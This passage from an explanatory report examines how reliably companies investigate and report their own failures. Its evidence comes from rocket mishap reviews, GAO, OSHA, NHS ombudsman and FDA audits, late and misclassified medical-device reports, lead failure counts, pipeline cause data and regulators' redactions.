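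### Outsiders have interests too

NASA was an unusually committed customer in both rocket cases. It had paid the two companies more than $700 million to help develop their vehicles, and each held a cargo contract worth up to $3.1 billion. Both of NASA's public summaries open with praise for the commercial cargo program. The Antares reviewers may have been right to conclude that NASA's approach to buying these flights was generally working as intended, but NASA was judging its own policy.

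NASA also had good reason to look hard for faults in the hardware, because it was preparing to launch a valuable satellite, Jason-3, on the same model of Falcon 9. NASA (2015) told Congress in a letter that its contract for that launch let it accept or reject any cause or corrective action SpaceX's board proposed. One would expect a customer in this position to be tough on the rocket and gentler on its own program. The CRS-7 review roughly fits that pattern, although the Antares team did criticize NASA.

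The office that reviewed CRS-7 had recently worked on certifying the Falcon 9 for NASA's use, so it knew the rocket well but risked having to admit that it had missed the bad strut. Its reviewers still identified a design error. A team with no connection to the rocket could have asked whether the certification work should have caught that error.

The federal officials on the Cyber Safety Review Board worked for a government that was both a Microsoft customer and a victim of the intrusion, and they came from agencies that had responded to it, such as the FBI. This could have made them harsher on Microsoft and easier on the government, although they did recommend changes to the federal program that approves cloud services. *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, however, judged that the board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

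Even people who call for an outside investigation may have a stake in it. After the CRS-7 failure, 14 members of Congress objected to SpaceX investigating itself. Reuters' *House panel asks NASA why it isn't probing SpaceX blast* (2015) noted that many of them represented districts with ties to United Launch Alliance, SpaceX's main competitor for military launches. Their objection was reasonable, but they might not have raised it about a company in their own districts.

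### What a fair comparison would need

In a fair test, someone would choose the failures at random from everything companies reported, and would do so before any investigator had reached a conclusion. The company and the outsiders would then need the same evidence and the same instructions about how far to trace the causes.

The outsiders should also work without seeing the company's conclusions. NASA had a voting member on Orbital's board, and its CRS-7 team reviewed SpaceX's list of possible causes. This gave NASA better information but made the two sides' agreement less independent than it looks. MacLean's experiments suggest that people who start with a theory will read later evidence as supporting it, and a company's draft report would give outsiders a very detailed theory to start with.

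Measuring how often independent investigators disagree with each other requires at least two outside teams. Suppose that a company and two outside teams each investigate the same 40 failures, and that the company blames its own management in 10 of them. If the outside teams blame management in 24 and 22, the company probably has a bias. If they blame management in 24 and 9, the company looks no more unusual than the second team, and the 24 could reflect the first team's habits. No pair of investigations in this section has that baseline, except perhaps for Deepwater Horizon, which several bodies investigated.

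Two outside teams could still share a mistake, such as a tendency to blame workers, so the comparison also needs a way to check whether their findings are true. Chevron's cement tests provided such a check for a physical claim. Claims about management are harder to check, and the closest substitute may be to see whether a company has fewer failures after fixing the problems outsiders identified.

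All this would be expensive, which is one reason regulators save second investigations for disasters. The FAA may be moving closer to a fair sample. GAO found that the agency now asks the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research center, to review launch companies' investigations almost by default. But a reviewer who begins with the company's work can't show what an investigator starting from scratch would have found.

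## Audits of companies' investigation reports

Public auditors have read many company reports at once, including reports on little-known failures. This gives them a better idea of how often ordinary reports fall short, which can't be learned from a single disaster that two teams investigated. Auditors usually check a report or case file against a written standard without reopening the case, so a poor result may mean that the company got the cause wrong or only that nobody filed proof of the repair.

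### Launch reports that stopped at the broken part

The 2023 GAO audit counted 49 company-led investigations among 50 launch mishaps. GAO's staff read 40 investigation reports and checked whether each identified a root cause, as FAA procedures define the term. All 40 fell under older FAA rules that did not require companies to find a root cause, but the procedures already directed FAA staff to determine whether each company had found one.

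Some reports identified only what had broken. One company concluded that its rocket had suffered a structural failure and did not ask how or why the structure failed. GAO did not publish a count of such reports, and FAA officials acknowledged only that "a number of" reports had not addressed root cause, which could mean four of the 40 or 30 of them. The missing count is the audit's biggest weakness, because it would have been the best available estimate of how often launch companies end their investigations too early.

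GAO found that other companies had traced some mishaps mainly to management practices or human error, including one in which a flight was aborted. So companies sometimes blame their own organizations, even though the incentives in the valve example would discourage it.

FAA officials said that reports had omitted root causes because the mishap program developed over time, and admitted that the agency should have checked them better. Although the FAA had supervised these investigations and could have sent any report back, its acceptance of a report didn't guarantee that the company had found a root cause. The reports also varied in length and format, and the FAA now recommends a more standard layout. These 40 reports can't show whether the legal duty that began in 2021 has produced better ones.

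### The Aerospace reviews and the FAA's reply

In 2020 the FAA hired the Aerospace Corporation to review selected company investigations. It had completed four reviews by August 2023 and was working on several others. The FAA chooses cases partly by how complex, serious and urgent they are, and partly by whether its own staff are busy, so the four are not a random sample.

GAO found that Aerospace's reviews identified larger, systemic causes that the companies' reports had left out. In one case, the company named two likely direct causes, and Aerospace also found problems with several of the company's basic development processes. NASA's parallel investigations of Antares and CRS-7 were broader than the companies' reports in much the same way.

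FAA officials agreed that Aerospace had explained the mishaps more broadly, but said this did not necessarily mean the companies' investigations were too narrow, because the FAA had asked Aerospace to include its observations and expected a broader analysis. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the FAA wanted Aerospace to assess how well the company had investigated and to suggest improvements, and a reviewer asked to do that will nearly always suggest something.

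But the reply doesn't settle whether the companies missed important causes. If weak development processes helped destroy the rocket, a company that fixed only the two direct causes left those processes in place, whatever the FAA had asked it to do. If Aerospace noticed weak processes that didn't contribute to the failure, the company's report may have been good enough. GAO described the systemic issues as causes of the mishaps, which supports the first possibility. Outsiders can't check, because the FAA has no plans to publish the reviews, which may contain trade secrets and export-controlled information.

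FAA officials also said they had never seen a company willfully try to hide a violation, and they believed that no company had ever failed to report one it found. Findings of noncompliance followed about 11 percent of mishaps, which would be five or six cases if the figure covers all 50.

It would help to know who discovered the violations behind the 11 percent. The officials' confidence has some basis if the companies reported all of them, but not if FAA inspectors found some that the companies had kept quiet about. The officials said that compliance investigations typically concern the launch countdown, when FAA inspectors may be watching anyway. A violation in a factory months earlier would be much easier to hide, so a record mainly of countdown problems is weak evidence about whether companies report other violations.

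The FAA evaluated its own process with input from people inside and outside the agency, and GAO accepted the evaluation in September 2025. The evaluation led the FAA to adopt software that tracks each mishap from beginning to end and to make its investigation documents easier for outside users to access. These are sensible administrative improvements, but GAO's summary mentions no new check on how many company reports reach a root cause, and the FAA still lacked criteria for letting a company lead an investigation.

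### Employers who investigate severe injuries

Launch companies write a few mishap reports a year, while American employers investigate thousands of severe injuries under much lighter supervision from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA).

Since January 2015, employers have had to tell OSHA within 24 hours about any work-related hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye. An OSHA area director then decides whether to send an inspector or ask the employer to investigate. OSHA expects employers who investigate to send it their findings and evidence that they have fixed the hazard. Through April 2017, employers carried out 14,834 of these investigations, while OSHA made 10,475 inspections in response to reported deaths and injuries.

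*OSHA Needs to Improve the Guidance for Its Fatality and Severe Injury* (Department of Labor Office of Inspector General, 2018) describes an audit of the program based on a random sample of 100 severe injuries from three OSHA regions. OSHA had inspected 37 of them and left 63 for the employers to investigate. The auditors compared the files with OSHA's guidance, which requires staff to record their main decisions and asks employers to document their repairs.

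In 50 of the 63 files, OSHA had not recorded why it let the employer investigate. In 37, it had no evidence that the employer had corrected the hazard. The auditors estimated that 87 percent of all employer investigations in the period had at least one of these problems.

That figure mostly describes OSHA's record-keeping. An employer may investigate well even if OSHA never recorded why it let the employer investigate. The 37 files without proof of a repair, or 59 percent of the sample, are more relevant to the employers' performance, but the repairs may still have happened. All 63 employers had described their planned corrective actions in detail. The auditors did their fieldwork in OSHA's offices, so they couldn't see whether the employers had carried out the plans, and they did not assess whether the employers had found the right causes.

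In one case, a freshly painted scale slid off a platform while a worker was hoisting it with an overhead crane, breaking both his ankles. The employer blamed the position of the crane and promised to add supports to keep loads from shifting and to train its painters and operators. OSHA closed the case one day after receiving the plan. In another case, a worker lost a finger that got caught between a piece of iron and some equipment. The employer's plan included revising its guidelines for backing up heavy equipment, and it is unclear how that change related to the injury. OSHA closed the case on the day the plan arrived.

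OSHA's guidance also advised its offices to pick closed cases at random and inspect those workplaces. This resembles the unannounced repeat readings that helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful. But OSHA had not monitored any employer investigations this way, so employers had little reason to expect a check. It also left employers to investigate cases it should have inspected itself. Of the 12,364 investigations it delegated through September 2016, 906 met its criteria for a mandatory inspection, nearly all under a program to prevent amputations.

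OSHA replied that the law requires employers only to report injuries, not to investigate them or prove that they fixed anything. Under the guidance, employers "should" send evidence of their repairs, but officials weren't sure they could require it. The program is therefore weaker than supervised self-investigation. OSHA agreed to document its decisions better and to take steps towards monitoring. The Department of Labor OIG lists only one of its four recommendations, about unreported injuries, as still open.

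A light program may still be better than what it replaced. Before 2015, employers had to report an incident's hospital admissions only if there were at least three. Under that rule, OSHA would probably never have heard of most of these injuries, and nobody would have asked the employer for an explanation.

### Hospitals that investigated patients' complaints

In England, patients unhappy with how a public hospital handled a complaint can take it to an ombudsman, who investigates again. The ombudsman's staff can then compare their own findings with the hospital's.

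The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's 2015 report, *A review into the quality of NHS complaints investigations*, started with 288 cases from 2014 in which someone alleged avoidable harm. It kept the 150 that involved serious harm or death at acute hospital trusts, the organizations that run England's general hospitals, whether or not the ombudsman had upheld the complaint.

Reviewers read each file and answered about two dozen questions, including whether the hospital had interviewed key staff, whether evidence was missing, whether the findings were reasonable, and whether the hospital had found out why things went wrong. When asked whether the investigation was adequate, they answered no in 61 of the 150 cases (40 percent), according to BBC News' *NHS complaints investigations inadequate, says review*.

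The hospitals had found failings related to avoidable harm in 14 cases, and the ombudsman found them in 52. The percentages in the review imply that all 14 were among the 52, so the hospitals missed failings in 38 cases. The hospitals tried to find the cause in only nine of the 14 cases where they had found failings.

The disagreements all run in one direction, as they would if there were bias, but this is partly because of how cases reach the ombudsman. Families had less reason to complain again if the hospital had admitted its mistake and explained it properly, so the sample contains few candid hospitals. The 40 percent therefore probably overstates how often hospitals in general investigate badly. The comparison also treats the ombudsman's view as correct, and the reviewers may have judged the hospitals' work more harshly because they already knew what their own office had found.

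In one case in the review, a one-day-old baby suffered permanent brain damage after serious errors during a blood transfusion. A close colleague of the pediatrician in charge that day investigated for the hospital. The colleague reviewed the notes but did not interview the clinical staff or take written statements from them. The parents waited three years for a proper explanation. Across the 150 cases, 90 percent of hospitals had a clinician review the care, but someone independent reviewed it in only 52 percent of cases. Staff at some trusts said clinicians were unwilling to review their colleagues' work.

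The reviewers found no significant difference between adequate and inadequate investigations in how often hospitals used interviews, written statements and independent reviews. These steps may matter less than what investigators do with the information they collect, which would fit the laboratory finding that formal methods do little to remove bias. The reviewers may also have rated investigations mainly by their conclusions, so that a careful investigation with the wrong conclusion counted as inadequate. Either way, a regulator can't assume that an investigation was good because the company followed every step in its plan.

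Hospital complaints managers had a much better opinion of the process. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman surveyed them at all 171 acute trusts, and 91 percent of the 104 who replied thought their trust had an adequate process for finding out why care went wrong. The two views don't directly contradict each other, because the managers were thinking of all their cases and the reviewers had seen the ones that ended in dispute. But only about six in ten managers thought their trust could prevent the same mistake from happening again.

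### FDA inspections of device makers

FDA inspectors visit factories and use a document called Form 483 to list conditions or practices that they judge may violate the agency's rules. They do not audit a sample of failure investigations. The FDA publishes yearly totals from the forms, but these are not comprehensive because inspectors prepare some forms by hand, according to its *Inspection Observations*.

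The latest full set of FDA inspection citations covers fiscal year 2025, which ended that September. *FY 2025 FDA Inspection Observations*, published by the trade website GMP Insiders, counted 2,660 citations of device makers. The most common problem was a missing or inadequate procedure for corrective action, with 279 citations, followed by poor complaint handling, with 211. Another 63 citations were for poor records of corrective actions. Among drug makers, failure to investigate discrepancies thoroughly was the second most common problem, with 164 of 2,837 citations.

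These are shares of citations, and a company can receive several at once. The number of inspections is a better denominator. *FDA inspections in 2025*, by the law firm Reed Smith, reports about 2,330 device inspections that year. Inspectors cited corrective action procedures in roughly 12 percent of them and complaint handling in 9 percent. Some companies were probably cited for both, so the percentages shouldn't be added.

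The rates are higher among companies with serious problems. According to ECA Academy's *FDA Warning Letter Statistics on Medical Devices*, the FDA sent device makers 44 warning letters over quality problems in fiscal 2025. Of these, 26 cited problems with corrective action and 23 with complaint files. Covington's *Quarterly Medical Device Warning Letters Update* (2026) covers twelve letters from April to June. Five alleged violations of the quality rules, and all five cited problems with corrective action.

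These figures don't measure how often companies identified the wrong cause. An inspector can cite a company for a badly written procedure even if its last ten investigations were sound, and most companies without a citation weren't inspected. About 29,000 device establishments were registered with the FDA in fiscal 2025, according to the agency's *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*, and the number of inspections that year was about 8 percent of that total. The law requires the FDA to choose sites by risk, using factors such as past recalls, so the citation rate among inspected sites should be higher than it would be across the industry.

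A clean inspection may also mean that the inspectors did not look at the relevant files. The FDA changed its inspection method in February 2026, when the new quality rule took effect. On most types of visit, inspectors must now look at all six areas of a company's quality system but need to select only one element in each (Masley-Joseph, 2026, *FDA's Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*). One area has seven elements, including internal audits, complaint handling and corrective action, so an inspector could meet the minimum by choosing internal audits, without looking at complaint handling or corrective action.

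The new rule makes the 2026 figures hard to compare with earlier ones. In June an FDA official ranked risk management first, corrective action second and complaint handling fourth among the problems that inspectors had cited under the rule (RAPS, *Risk management systems should be constantly evolving, FDA official says*). By August risk management accounted for more than 20 percent of citations (Mullen and Petrikovsky 2026, *The QMSR is Here*). Corrective action has probably slipped from first place because the rule now emphasizes risk management, so its lower rank is not good evidence that companies have begun to investigate better.

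Inspectors' descriptions are more informative than their totals about how investigations go wrong. In *FDA officials say risk management is biggest hurdle for inspections under QMSR* (Craven, 2026), FDA inspector Katelyn Staub-Zamperini describes it as a warning sign when a company assigns a risk score to a possible problem, then calculates a different score while investigating the problem after it happens. Staub-Zamperini said that a problem first rated high-risk should be treated that way when it occurs. A company that lowers the score once it has to act on it shows something close to bias, although the inspector gave no figure for how often this happens.

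Inspectors at the UK medicines regulator, MHRA, have made similar complaints. MHRA's *A fresh look at an old topic* (2020) attributes roughly 10 percent of the deficiencies in its 2018 data directly to poor investigations. It warns companies against naming human error as the root cause before ruling out faults in the system, especially when several people have made the same mistake. It also criticizes risk assessments written to justify a decision, because they tend to include only the supporting arguments. The inspectors' experience doesn't show whether companies blame workers out of self-interest or, as in MacLean's experiments, out of habit.

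### Comparing the audits

| Audit | Sample | Standard | Share judged inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2023 | 40 launch mishap reports | The FAA's definition of a root cause | "Some," with no count |
| Aerospace, by August 2023 | 4 launch investigations chosen by the FAA | Reviewers' own assessment of the company's investigation | No pass mark; broader causes than the companies named |
| Department of Labor OIG, 2018 | 63 employer investigations from a random sample of 100 injuries | OSHA's guidance on recording decisions and proving repairs | 87 percent (estimate); 59 percent of the sample lacked proof of repair |
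| Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, 2015 | 150 hospital investigations that ended in a further complaint | Reviewers' answers to a list of questions | 40 percent |
| FDA inspections, fiscal 2025 | About 2,330 device inspections, chosen partly by risk | Federal quality rules | About 12 percent for corrective action procedures; 9 percent for complaint handling |

The figures in the last column don't show whether employers, hospitals or device makers investigate best, because they come from different kinds of samples and measure different things. The 87 percent comes from a random sample but measures paperwork. The 40 percent comes closest to measuring whether investigators got the right answer, but its sample consists of disputed cases. Nobody has drawn a random sample of company investigations and then worked through the evidence again.

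Auditors also have a stake in what they find. Inspectors general and GAO exist to find weaknesses in government programs, and an audit that found none would attract little attention. The ombudsman used the hospital results to argue for national training and common principles of investigation. These interests could make auditors judge reports harshly, but they can't easily explain the most concrete findings. The FAA and OSHA both conceded problems in their own files, and regulators don't usually do that unless the auditors are right.

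## Missing, late and redacted reports

Auditors can judge only the reports that companies file. A company can leave a failure out of the record, report it months late or put it in the wrong category, and a regulator can keep a report from the public. Any of these makes the record less complete and distorts failure rates calculated from it. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts the widest gaps where outsiders are least likely to notice a failure, so medical devices are the natural place to look first.

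### Late reports about devices

*Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) covers 4,432,548 reports that the FDA received from 3,028 manufacturers between September 2019 and December 2022, including 13,587 about deaths. For each report, the study compares the date the manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. The normal deadline is 30 days.

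| Time between learning of the event and reporting it | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days or less | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group's press release, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, announced that over 1.2 million reports had missed the deadline. That figure includes all the reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which were probably on time. The recorded dates show that 600,497 reports, or 13.5 percent, were late. If every report without a usable date was also late, the share would be 29 percent. Both percentages assume that the usable dates manufacturers gave were correct, which the researchers could not check.

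Two thirds of the provably late reports arrived more than six months after the company learned of the event. These long delays look more like backlogs that companies cleared all at once than slight slowness, which would have made most late reports miss the deadline by days or weeks. For example, BD, which makes infusion pumps, told MedTech Dive that its late reports came from a review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, which followed an inspection in March 2020. BD said they were not customer complaints it had delayed reporting.

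If BD is right, many of these reports exist because someone inspected the company. A manufacturer that never reviewed its old service records would look more punctual than BD, although it would have told the FDA less. The study measures how late reports were, and it can't count events that companies never reported.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for 54.8 percent of the late reports, according to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025). Most companies can evidently meet the deadline, and the FDA could deal with much of the problem by pursuing a handful of firms. Everhart and colleagues recommended warning letters and follow-up enforcement. They also suggested that the FDA require the notification date on electronic reports, which would be an easy way to address the 15.5 percent.

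About 7 percent of death reports were provably late, compared with 13 percent of injury reports and 14 percent of malfunction reports. But reports on the riskiest class of devices were late more often than those on the safest, at 22.4 percent against 6.9 percent, not counting reports with unusable dates. The researchers couldn't say why companies were late or whether the delays had harmed anyone.

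### Deaths in other categories

A company that reports on time still has to classify the event as a death, an injury, a malfunction or something else. The FDA requires it to report the event as a death if the device may have caused or contributed to one, or if the cause of death is unknown.

Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration*, used software to search the FDA's public database, MAUDE, for reports whose text suggested that a patient had died. They found 290,141 reports from 1991 to 2020, of which the companies or hospitals that filed them had classified 151,145 as deaths. The researchers read a random 1,000 of the rest and found that the patient had died in 23 percent of them.

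That percentage is the share of the roughly 139,000 remaining reports that described a death, not the share of deaths that were misfiled. That is about 31,500 deaths. Adding the 151,145 correctly labelled ones gives about 182,700 deaths in all, so companies and hospitals had filed about 17 percent of deaths under another category.

Some of the 17 percent may not be errors. If a malfunctioning device did no harm and the patient later died of cancer, "malfunction" is the right category even though the text mentions a death. In a statement to MedTech Dive, the FDA similarly objected that an analysis has to consider the context in which a report uses the word. Madris Kinard, one of the study's authors and a former FDA official, agreed that a mislabelled report doesn't always mean that an unsafe device killed someone. Kinard also runs the company that developed the search software, and so has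 some commercial interest in finding that the database needs better searching.

The study could also have missed deaths, because the software found only reports that mentioned one. Nobody has compared a sample of the reports with patients' medical records, which would show how many of the labels were wrong.

Misfiling matters more if the FDA reads some categories more carefully than others. Lalani and colleagues wrote that the agency routinely reviews every report classified as a death but not every injury or malfunction report. The FDA replied that it reviews all of them. Kinard counted about 150,000 reports a month in 2021, up from 65,000 in 2014, so most of the FDA's reviews must be brief.

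Manufacturers file over 95 percent of the reports, so what the FDA knows also depends on which complaints they pass on. The most striking example in the study is Essure, a permanent birth control device. Between 2002 and 2013, 32,000 women reported problems to the manufacturer, while the FDA received 1,023 reports, about 3 percent as many. Manufacturers don't have to report minor side effects, but Essure's manufacturer decided which complaints were minor, and the FDA could not review those decisions without seeing the complaints.

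### The FDA's second database

For about two decades, the FDA itself kept many reports out of public view. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting program, which began in 1997, a manufacturer could ask to send periodic summaries of well-known problems with a particular device instead of individual reports. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions, according to *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* by Jeff Shuren, who was then in charge of its device center.

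The program had a sensible purpose. Larry Kessler, the FDA official who proposed it, recalled that about 15 staff were trying to review thousands of reports a month, many of them nearly identical. A spreadsheet made it easier to notice a new problem or a sudden increase in an old one.

But doctors who searched MAUDE did not know what was missing. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a KFF Health News investigation, found that companies publicly filed 84 reports in 2016 of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations. They sent nearly 10,000 malfunction reports to the non-public database, so MAUDE held less than 1 percent of the total. The investigation found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the non-public database since 2016. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched MAUDE after a stapler locked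 up during an appendix operation and found nothing. Robert Califf, who had recently run the FDA, told the reporters he had never heard of the program.

Other exemptions covered injuries alleged in lawsuits and deaths recorded in medical registries. One maker of pelvic mesh attached a spreadsheet of 1,175 alleged injuries to what appeared in public as a single injury report. Since 2016, Edwards Lifesciences had reported in summary form more than 1,800 deaths of patients with one type of heart valve. The company said this avoided duplicate reports, which are a real problem when a hospital, a registry and a manufacturer all report the same death.

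The companies were following rules that the FDA had agreed to, so this was not concealment in the ordinary sense, but it could still help them sell devices. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports. A competitor without an exemption could also look worse because its reports were public. Medtronic, whose subsidiary Covidien led the stapler market, had used exemptions for its staplers until July 2017, and its main rival, Ethicon, said it had not.

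In 2019 the FDA revoked the last exemptions under the summary program and released the old reports. KFF Health News counted 5.7 million of them, while ICIJ's *FDA releases vast trove of hidden medical device injury and malfunction reports* puts the total at more than 6 million. A newer program still lets companies summarize many malfunctions each quarter, but the summaries go into MAUDE and can't cover deaths or serious injuries. Because one entry can stand for many malfunctions, counting entries still understates the total.

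The FDA had been receiving reports of stapler malfunctions for almost 20 years when the investigation appeared. It began reviewing the safety of staplers soon afterward, and later put them under stricter oversight. The timing suggests that the FDA acted because the public could now see numbers the agency already had, though a review may have been coming anyway.

### Counting only the parts that come back

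Some failures go uncounted because the manufacturer never gets the broken part. The best-studied example is lead failure. A lead is the wire that connects an implanted defibrillator or pacemaker to the heart. Manufacturers traditionally calculated failure rates from leads that hospitals removed and returned.

Surgeons usually remove a lead only if the patient has an infection or already has several leads, according to NEJM Clinician, so many failed leads stay in the body. Hospitals also don't return every lead they remove. In one study that followed patients with St. Jude leads, hospitals returned 39 percent of the leads they removed. An editorial on the study put the historical rate at 1 percent (Cardiovascular Business' *Take the lead*).

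Suppose a company sells 10,000 leads, of which 500 fail within five years, and surgeons remove 200 of the 500. The company's failure rate then depends mostly on the hospitals' habits:

| | Hospitals return 39% | Hospitals return 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Leads sold | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Leads that fail | 500 | 500 |
| Failed leads removed | 200 | 200 |
| Failed leads returned | 78 | 2 |
| Failure rate from returned leads | 0.78% | 0.02% |
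| True failure rate | 5% | 5% |

The company's rate is less than a sixth of the true rate in the first column and 1/250 of it in the second. This could happen even if everyone at the company tested the returned leads perfectly and reported the results honestly. Removal also often damages leads, so the laboratory may not be able to confirm that all 78 had failed in the patient.

Returned parts can also mislead people who are comparing products. If the two columns were rival models, the first would appear 39 times worse even though both fail equally often. A single model's apparent failure rate could also jump after bad publicity, if hospitals started to return more leads.

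The company could correct its estimate if it knew what share of failed leads surgeons removed and what share of the removed leads came back. Here those shares are 0.4 and 0.39. Dividing the 78 returned leads by 0.39 gives the 200 removed, and dividing 200 by 0.4 gives the 500 failures. But the company can learn those shares only by following patients whose leads were never returned.

Manufacturers know about this problem. Medtronic's *Method for Estimating Lead Performance* explains that only a small fraction of leads are returned and that these can't be assumed to represent the rest. Adding complaints doesn't solve this, because doctors don't report every failure to the company. Medtronic instead bases its estimates on a registry that follows patients from the time they receive the device, and has used it to evaluate more than 131,000 leads. The company runs the registry, but an independent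 committee has classified the events since 2011.

A registry has its own distortions. Medtronic's estimates include problems the lead may not have caused, such as a lead moving out of place, and leave out anything that happens in the first 30 days after implantation, which the company attributes to the implant procedure. These choices are published, so an outsider can allow for them, but a count of returned parts gives no way to tell how many failures are missing.

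Independent researchers have also collected failure data from hospitals. In late 2007 they surveyed all 23 Canadian centers that implant defibrillators about Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead, which the company had just withdrawn because it tended to fracture. The lead had failed in 80 of 6,181 patients, or 1.29 percent over 21 months, which was the best estimate of the real rate according to an accompanying editorial (The Gray Sheet's *Research In Brief*). At one German hospital, leads of various kinds implanted between 1992 and 2005 failed and needed surgery in 148 of 990 patients, or 15 percent, over an average of about two and a half years. The two figures can't be compared because they cover different leads and define failure differently, but both use the number of patients as the denominator, which is the right one.

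Missing parts make it harder to count failures and to find their causes. In the St. Jude study, engineers never examined 61 percent of the removed leads, so they could not look for root causes in those. Regulators can require a company to investigate, but the company often needs a hospital to return the used part, and the hospital has little reason to do so.

### Pipeline operators choose the cause

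Outsiders are more likely to notice a pipeline rupture than a failed lead, but the public data on why pipelines fail come from forms that operators fill in themselves. Using these data, GAO's *Pipeline Safety* (2022) found that manufacturing defects in fittings, flanges and valves had contributed to 23 of 1,529 accidents on interstate transmission pipelines from 2016 to 2020, or 1.5 percent.

GAO reached that number by filtering the forms. Operators had named equipment failure as the main cause in 730 accidents, and 277 of those involved a fitting, flange or valve. In 23 of the 277, the operator had also selected "manufacturing defect" from a list of contributing causes. That field is optional. PHMSA expects operators to complete optional fields when they know the answer, but an empty field could mean that the part was sound, that the operator didn't find out, or that the operator skipped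 the question. Operators can select a manufacturing defect only if they chose equipment failure as the main cause.

The 23 is therefore a minimum. If a quarter of the other 254 accidents also involved an unreported defect, the total would be about 87, or just under 6 percent. Even if all 277 did, the share would be 18 percent. GAO's conclusion that such defects rarely contribute to accidents can hold even if many answers are missing, unless operators also recorded many defective parts under the wrong main cause.

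If companies prefer to blame suppliers, as the theory predicts, operators would be more likely to select this cause too often than too rarely. They may have been reluctant to select it because they are responsible for checking the parts they install, or because proving a defect takes laboratory work they couldn't finish before the form was due. After the Keystone rupture of April 2025, the root cause analysis that supported a finding of a manufacturing defect took five months. That defect was in the pipe itself, so an identical accident between 2016 and 2020 would not have been among GAO's 23.

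GAO judged the data reliable enough after reviewing PHMSA's reports, looking for outliers and interviewing officials. It also read the operators' descriptions of the 23 accidents. These steps can catch typing errors and odd values, but not cases where an operator reported the wrong cause. Better evidence came from NTSB officials, who told GAO that they rarely see accidents caused by defective components in their investigations. But they mostly investigate serious accidents, and none of the 23 killed or injured anyone.

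A fairly cheap check would be to take a random sample of the 254 accidents, have an outside laboratory test whatever parts the operators still had, and compare the results with the forms. This check would run into the returned-lead problem if operators had already scrapped most of the parts.

Operators also make the first estimate of how much oil they have spilled. After the December 2022 Keystone rupture in Kansas, the company first reported a spill of 14,000 barrels and later announced that it had recovered about 98 percent of the oil. That percentage depends on the company's own estimate of the spill. PHMSA could compare operators' first and final estimates across many accidents. If most revisions were upward, that would suggest operators tend to start low, since random errors would go in both directions.

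Most leaks don't get an analysis that would correct a wrong answer on the operator's form. Keystone leaked 22 times between 2010 and 2020, and regulators required the company to investigate the four largest leaks, according to ENR (2023), a construction trade magazine. For the other 18, the public depends mainly on what the operator entered.

### What companies and regulators black out

A regulator may have a full report that the public can read only in part. For example, PHMSA posted a redacted version of the root cause analysis of the Kansas rupture by Flamberg and colleagues. To justify the redactions, its cover cites three exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets people request federal records. The exemptions protect confidential business information whose release could help competitors, information whose release could endanger someone's life or safety, and personal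 privacy.

These are reasonable things to protect, since a map of a pipeline's weak points could help a saboteur and an interviewed welder may not want to be named in a public document. But TC Oil itself chose what to black out, including the names of the construction contractor and the pipe manufacturer, although ENR reported that PHMSA had reviewed its choices.

The redactions left the company's own mistakes visible, such as TC Oil's underestimate of the risk from a bend that had been squeezed out of shape. But they removed the name of the construction contractor, which another pipeline company may also have hired. That company would want to know, because the analysis found that loads during construction had most likely overstressed the bend. The redactions also removed the measured distortion, which would help another operator decide how seriously to take a similar bend.

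The choice of which names to redact looks inconsistent. The public version names Canadoil Asia, whose faulty fittings TC Oil had replaced in 2010, but blacks out the manufacturers of the pipe and elbow that broke, even though the analysis found their materials satisfactory. It may be fair to protect a supplier that did nothing wrong. Hiding the contractor's name is harder to justify, unless naming it could prejudice a lawsuit, and a lawsuit isn't among the reasons given on the cover.

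The FAA releases less. Besides trade secrets, it has to protect export-controlled information, which federal law restricts because foreign governments could use it to build missiles. Journalists obtained SpaceX's report on the January 2025 Starship explosion only through a freedom of information request, and it was heavily redacted.

SpaceX tracked the debris from an exploded Starship partly with videos taken by cruise passengers and guests at a Caribbean resort, according to *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship* (Vogell and Philip, 2026). SpaceX's report to the FAA, sent two weeks after the explosion, included maps of where people had filmed. But the FAA refused to release information that would indicate where the debris fell.

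An engine's design is plainly a trade secret, and a detailed debris map might tell an expert something about how the rocket broke apart. But the government withheld the map even though tourists had already filmed the debris and posted the videos online. The map also matters for public safety. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026) found in *We’re Too Close to the Debris* that at least 21 planes appeared to turn suddenly to leave or avoid the danger zone after the explosion, although debris damaged none of them. The FAA closed the airspace for 86 minutes.

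SpaceX may also have been slow to warn the FAA. According to FAA documents described by To Vima, the company did not immediately report the explosion on the hotline that launch companies must use. Flying's *SpaceX Waited to Alert FAA About Starship Explosion* put the reported delay at 15 minutes and said some controllers had learned of the explosion from pilots. SpaceX denied the report, saying no aircraft were at risk and the debris stayed within areas agreed in advance. People were filming the explosion from beaches, so the company could not have hoped to hide it. Any delay was therefore probably a failure of procedure, which a stronger incentive to report might not have prevented.

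A debris map would let airlines and island governments check SpaceX's claim that everything fell where it was supposed to. They wouldn't need the engine data, so the FAA could black out those pages.

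## Do companies fail less after investigating themselves?

Even a late, narrow and heavily redacted report can prevent the next failure if the company fixes the right thing. The most direct test of an investigation is therefore whether the company fails less often afterwards than it otherwise would have. Researchers have mostly checked whether companies with more past failures, recalls or confessions did better later. They have generally assumed, without measuring it, that these companies investigated what went wrong.

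### Learning from failed launches

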